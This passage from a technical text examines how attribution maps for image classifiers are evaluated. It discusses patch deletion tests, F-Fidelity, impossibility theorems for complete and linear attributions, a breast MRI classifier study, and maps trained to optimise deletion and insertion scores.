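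They repeated the removal test on CIFAR-10 after enlarging the images to 224×224 pixels. The ResNet-50's predictions again changed after fewer random patches were removed, while the transformer kept its predictions even with large parts of the image missing. Enlarging an image adds no detail, and each 16×16 patch covers only about five of the original pixels. CIFAR-10 also has no class that looks like a pattern of black squares. The bias therefore doesn't require detailed photographs or a "crossword puzzle" class. Both networks had first been trained on ImageNet, which the transformer needed to reach high accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the bias might still require that training.

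### Testing one patch at a time

A convolutional network can't leave a blank patch out of its computation, so Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, fine-tune the network on images with blank patches before they test its maps. To compute their in-domain single-deletion score, they divide an ImageNet photograph into a 4×4 grid, delete one patch at a time, and record how far the logit of the target class falls. They also add up the map's values within each patch. The score is the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 drops.

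Suppose there were only four patches, with sums of 5, 3, 2 and 1 and drops of 2.0, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The map ranks the second and third patches in the wrong order, so the rank correlation is 0.8.

Fine-tuning leaves half of the images intact and removes one random patch from each of the others. The test uses the same mixture, because it compares each intact image with copies that lack one patch. The position of the missing patch is random and doesn't depend on the class, so mask leakage can't occur.

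Hesse and colleagues tested 23 attribution methods, most of them on a ResNet-50. The table compares some of their scores before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | Original ResNet-50 | Fine-tuned ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline image | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Gradient, absolute value | 0.18 | 0.13 |
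| Gradient×input | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Grad-CAM lost its lead after fine-tuning, so part of that lead probably came from the original network's response to unfamiliar images. A random map would score 0 on average, and even the best method's ranking of the patches was only weakly related to the measured ranking.

Changing the fill from zero to random values or a blur barely changed the ranking of the methods (rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96), whereas in the removal tests on CIFAR-10 the top-ranked method changed with the fill colour. But a patch in the 4×4 grid is 56×56 pixels at the usual input size, larger than a whole CIFAR-10 image. When Hesse and colleagues used an 8×8 grid, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06. The test therefore doesn't support reading fine detail into these maps.

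BagNet-33, which classifies a photograph by adding up evidence from small regions, scored 0.80 with its own built-in maps. We would expect this if the evidence adds up, because deleting one patch then has much the same effect whatever the other patches contain. The score therefore partly measures how simple the network is. Deeper ResNets scored lower than shallow ones, and the transformer scored lower than the ResNet-50.

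Fine-tuning may also change the behavior the maps are meant to explain. When Hesse and colleagues deleted the most damaging patch from each photograph, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 34 percentage points before fine-tuning and by 23 afterwards. They take the smaller drop as a sign that the damaged images have become familiar, but the network may also have learned to use other evidence when a patch is missing. The fine-tuned network's confidence in the target class differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned and original networks behave similarly, though 0.049 is more than a third of the difference between the two architectures.

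Redundancy also remains a problem, since single deletions can't detect it. Hesse and colleagues accept this limit because every explanation has to simplify the network, and they see no single correct level of simplification.

The 16 measured drops that serve as the answer key are themselves an attribution map. Occlusion with the same patches would produce the same map, so it would get a perfect score by definition. A user who only wants to know about single patches could make this map with 17 passes through the network, without any of the 23 methods.

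### Deleting a random part of what the map highlights

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, delete many pixels at once, but never more than the network has met in fine-tuning. They first fine-tune a copy of the network on images that lack a random selection of up to 10% of their pixels. Then they take the s highest-ranked pixels of a map and delete a random part of them:

number deleted = the smaller of s/2 and 10% of the image

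For a 32×32 image, the second limit is 102 pixels. If s is 100, they delete a random 50 of the top 100 pixels. If s is 500, they delete 102, because 250 would exceed the limit. They repeat this 50 times and measure how much the copy's accuracy falls. They compute a second score the same way, but delete pixels outside the top s. If the map is good, this should lower accuracy little or not at all.

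The main experiments used CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64×64 images in 200 classes. Setting a random 5% of the pixels to zero lowered an ordinary small ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.2% to 56.7%, and setting 10% to zero lowered it to 41.8%. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was about 73% whether 0%, 5% or 10% of the pixels were missing. A vision transformer's accuracy fell less, from 50.3% to 39.9% with 10% of the pixels missing, but fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on intact images by about three points.

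Zheng and colleagues checked the test itself using maps with a known order of quality. They took one map of each image and added increasing amounts of noise to make six versions, from clean to fully random. A test that removes important pixels should rank the clean version best. In their convention, a correlation of −1 means the test ranked the six versions correctly, and +1 means it ranked them in exactly the reverse order. These are the results for the ResNet on CIFAR-100.

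| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared | Grad-CAM | Layer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | −0.68 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Random partial removal without fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −0.26 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps in almost exactly the wrong order, with the noisiest at the top, possibly because of the shape of the holes. A clean Grad-CAM map removes one compact region, while a noisy one removes pixels scattered across the picture. Scattered blank pixels badly disrupt an ordinary network, as the fall to 56.7% shows, so removal without retraining favors noisy maps. Under ROAR, the retrained network may be able to infer the class from a compact hole. Whatever the cause, the bias here is against smooth maps, whereas Song and colleagues found that blurring usually helped a map.

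Of the four tests, only F-Fidelity had the right sign in all three columns, but its −0.26 is far from −1. On Tiny-ImageNet, it reached −1.00 for both SmoothGrad-Squared and Grad-CAM.

The noise experiment compares one map only with noisier versions of itself. If we started with an edge drawing and mixed in noise, F-Fidelity might well rank those six versions correctly too. The experiment usefully shows that F-Fidelity responds to noise, but not that it can distinguish a faithful map from one that only covers the object.

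The copy is also a different network from the one being explained. Zheng and colleagues found that the more pixels they removed during fine-tuning, the less the copy's predictions agreed with the original network's, and they chose 10% as a compromise. Their evidence that fine-tuning preserves the maps is a visual comparison of Grad-CAM maps from the two networks.

They also prove that the curve of scores could reveal how many pixels matter. Under idealised conditions, the score rises until s reaches the number of pixels in the most influential group, and later falls as the selection includes less important pixels. Coloured MNIST digits that filled 10 to 25% of the picture roughly followed this pattern. The proof assumes that all pixels within a group have equal influence and that the map comes from exact Shapley values. Neither assumption is realistic for a photograph.

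The test uses one fine-tuned copy of the model for every attribution method, so it suits larger images better than ROAR does. Comparing two methods on Tiny-ImageNet took 4,026 seconds, against 7,378 for ROAR. On ImageNet, however, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on only 5,000 images and tested it on 500 of the same images. Grad-CAM scored higher than the gradient in that test, 0.112 to 0.067. They warn that this copy is suitable only for comparing methods within that set of images.

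### What a complete and linear map cannot tell

Better tests don't help if the map lacks the information the reader wants. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this is the case when the reader asks a common question, how the output changes if one feature moves slightly from its current value. The reader has to choose between two possible answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls", using only the map.

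The theorem has four conditions:

1. The attribution method is complete, so the scores add up to the output for this image minus the average output for the baseline.
2. The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that the method would give to its own function alone.
3. At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the reader is asking about.
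4. The possible models include enough piecewise linear functions that behave in either way near the image. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the present value 1, and compare

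f(x) = x and g(x) = min(3x, 2 − x)

Both functions are 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But if x rises slightly above 1, f rises and g falls. If the method is also linear, the example extends to whole images. When a network's output is f or g of one pixel plus functions of the other pixels, that pixel gets a score of 1 with either function.

A score of zero is no more informative. The function min(2x, 2 − 2x) is 0 at both 0 and 1, so the score is 0, but near 1 the output falls by twice as much as x rises. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that wrongly took Shapley values near zero as proof that an eligibility rule had no effect.

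The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including awkward ones such as g, so the theorem doesn't show that Integrated Gradients misleads people about most trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues do give some evidence on that point. They found that such methods can also fail on average, both for random polynomials and in experiments on eight datasets that included images.

Most methods still describe a linear model correctly. The plain gradient, which isn't complete, gives the right answer in all three examples (1, −1 and −2), but only for changes so small that the slope stays the same. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens when a pixel is deleted by changing it all the way to its baseline value. For a sum of single-pixel functions, a complete and linear score exactly equals the drop this deletion causes, but when pixels interact, as in the two-eye detector, the two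 no longer match.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then answering it by running the model on many changed inputs. In the example, evaluating the function at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 is enough to answer the question. To find out whether a watermark affects a prediction, a user can vary the watermark and watch the output, which takes few passes through the network however large the photograph is. If the user has no particular feature in mind, the number of candidate features grows with the size of the image, and the theorem does not make that search easier.

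### Seven methods on breast scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a study from September 2026, applies removal tests to a medical classifier. The classifier treats an MRI scan of one breast as a stack of slices, processes the slices with a vision transformer and combines them with a second transformer. It then chooses between no lesion, a benign lesion and a malignant one. It classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly.

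The study compares seven attribution methods and four ways of removing patches. Three replace a patch with a single value, either far darker than any real scan, far brighter than any real scan, or equal to the darkest value in the image. The fourth, attention masking, keeps the patch out of the transformer's calculations, much as dropping a token does. The study removes the most relevant patches first. The score is the network's average confidence as patches are removed, so lower is better.

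| Method | Very dark | Darkest in image | Very bright | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With very dark patches, the best method beats a random order by only 0.009. A network that spread its confidence evenly over the three classes would score 0.333, so confidence must have collapsed almost at once, whichever patches were removed first. With attention masking, the gap is 0.176. This is good evidence that how patches are removed determines whether a test can detect anything.

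*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* also concludes that the ranking of the methods depends strongly on how patches are removed, but its numbers support that less well. In every column, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout come first and second, with overlapping confidence intervals, and HiResCAM is behind Grad-SAM. The order depends more on the type of test. When patches are added back to an empty image, starting with the most relevant, HiResCAM comes third and clearly beats Grad-SAM, 0.583 to 0.525.

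The second pitfall in the study is comparing methods that explain a chosen class with methods that can't. Some transformer methods only follow the network's attention, the weights that control how much each patch draws on the others, so they give the same map for every class. For a fair comparison, the study takes the methods that do explain a chosen class and averages their maps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's score then worsens from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random order. Much of its lead therefore came from being given the class to explain, and a comparison that mixes the two kinds of method would wrongly credit that lead to the method itself.

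In one malignant case, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, but their scores over the test set differed widely. A radiologist who checked only whether each map covered the lesion would have had no reason to prefer one over another.

### Maps trained to pass the test

Newer methods for vision transformers are increasingly optimized for removal scores as well as evaluated with them. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network to produce maps that do well on deletion and insertion, two of the most widely used scores. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first and averages the class probability that remains, so a lower score is better. Insertion adds pixels to a blank or blurred image in the same order, and a higher score is better.

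Deletion and insertion are the old removal tests under other names. Deletion is MoRF, except that it measures the remaining probability instead of the drop. Insertion is LeRF in reverse, because showing only the top 30% of pixels gives the same image as removing the bottom 70%. Both tests therefore still have the faults that Tomsett and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

Training on these scores is difficult because they depend only on the order of the pixels. A small change in a pixel's score usually leaves the order unchanged, so there is no gradient. Schinagl and colleagues let each pixel occupy several ranks at once, with weights that depend on how close its score is to the target value for each rank. If two pixels have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the targets are 1 and 0.5, and the sharpness setting is 0.1, the first pixel occupies first place with a weight of 0.92 and the second with 0.08. They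 also add random noise during training so that the network is trained on different orders. The weights give a soft mask, so gradients can pass back through the fixed classifier and the mask to the network that draws the maps.

If such maps then score best on deletion and insertion, this shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence that the maps are faithful. The training rewards any arrangement of holes that lowers the classifier's confidence, whether the holes remove evidence or merely confuse the classifier. Carter and colleagues' search, which also chose pixels by checking a network's confidence, ended with specks that no person could recognise. Aware of this danger, Schinagl and colleagues rank regions instead of single pixels during training, partly to avoid what they call shortcut artifacts. They also vary the grid so that the maps don't adapt to one division of the image.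 These precautions are sensible, and blank patches confuse transformers less than they confuse convolutional networks. But the precautions only limit how strange the altered images are, and don't measure how much strangeness remains.

Two other methods go further by optimizing the scores that people would use to judge them. Metric-Driven Attributions searches for the best order of patches for each image, and Less is More improves an existing map by greedily choosing a few regions.

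Schinagl and colleagues also present it as a strength that their maps are sharp and follow object outlines. That makes the maps more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. Sharpness is also hard to verify on a transformer. The cleanest way to remove part of an image is to drop a whole token, but a token covers 16×16 pixels, so dropping tokens can't confirm a boundary that runs through one.

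CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. To use it as a classifier, someone writes a list of descriptions, and the softmax function turns their scores into probabilities. If "a dog" scores 3 and "a cat" scores 1, the probability of "a dog" is 0.88. Adding "a puppy" with a score of 3 lowers it to 0.47, although neither the image nor the model has changed. A deletion curve based on this probability would therefore depend on the list as well as the map. Using the raw matching score avoids that problem, but doesn't solve the problems with blank patches and redundancy.

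A stricter test of any of these methods would remove parts of the image in a way that was not used in training. If the maps were learned using black or blurred pixels, the test could drop tokens instead. It could also include maps that the same method produced for a second transformer, as Jain and colleagues did with LIME, to check whether the score depends on the network being explained.
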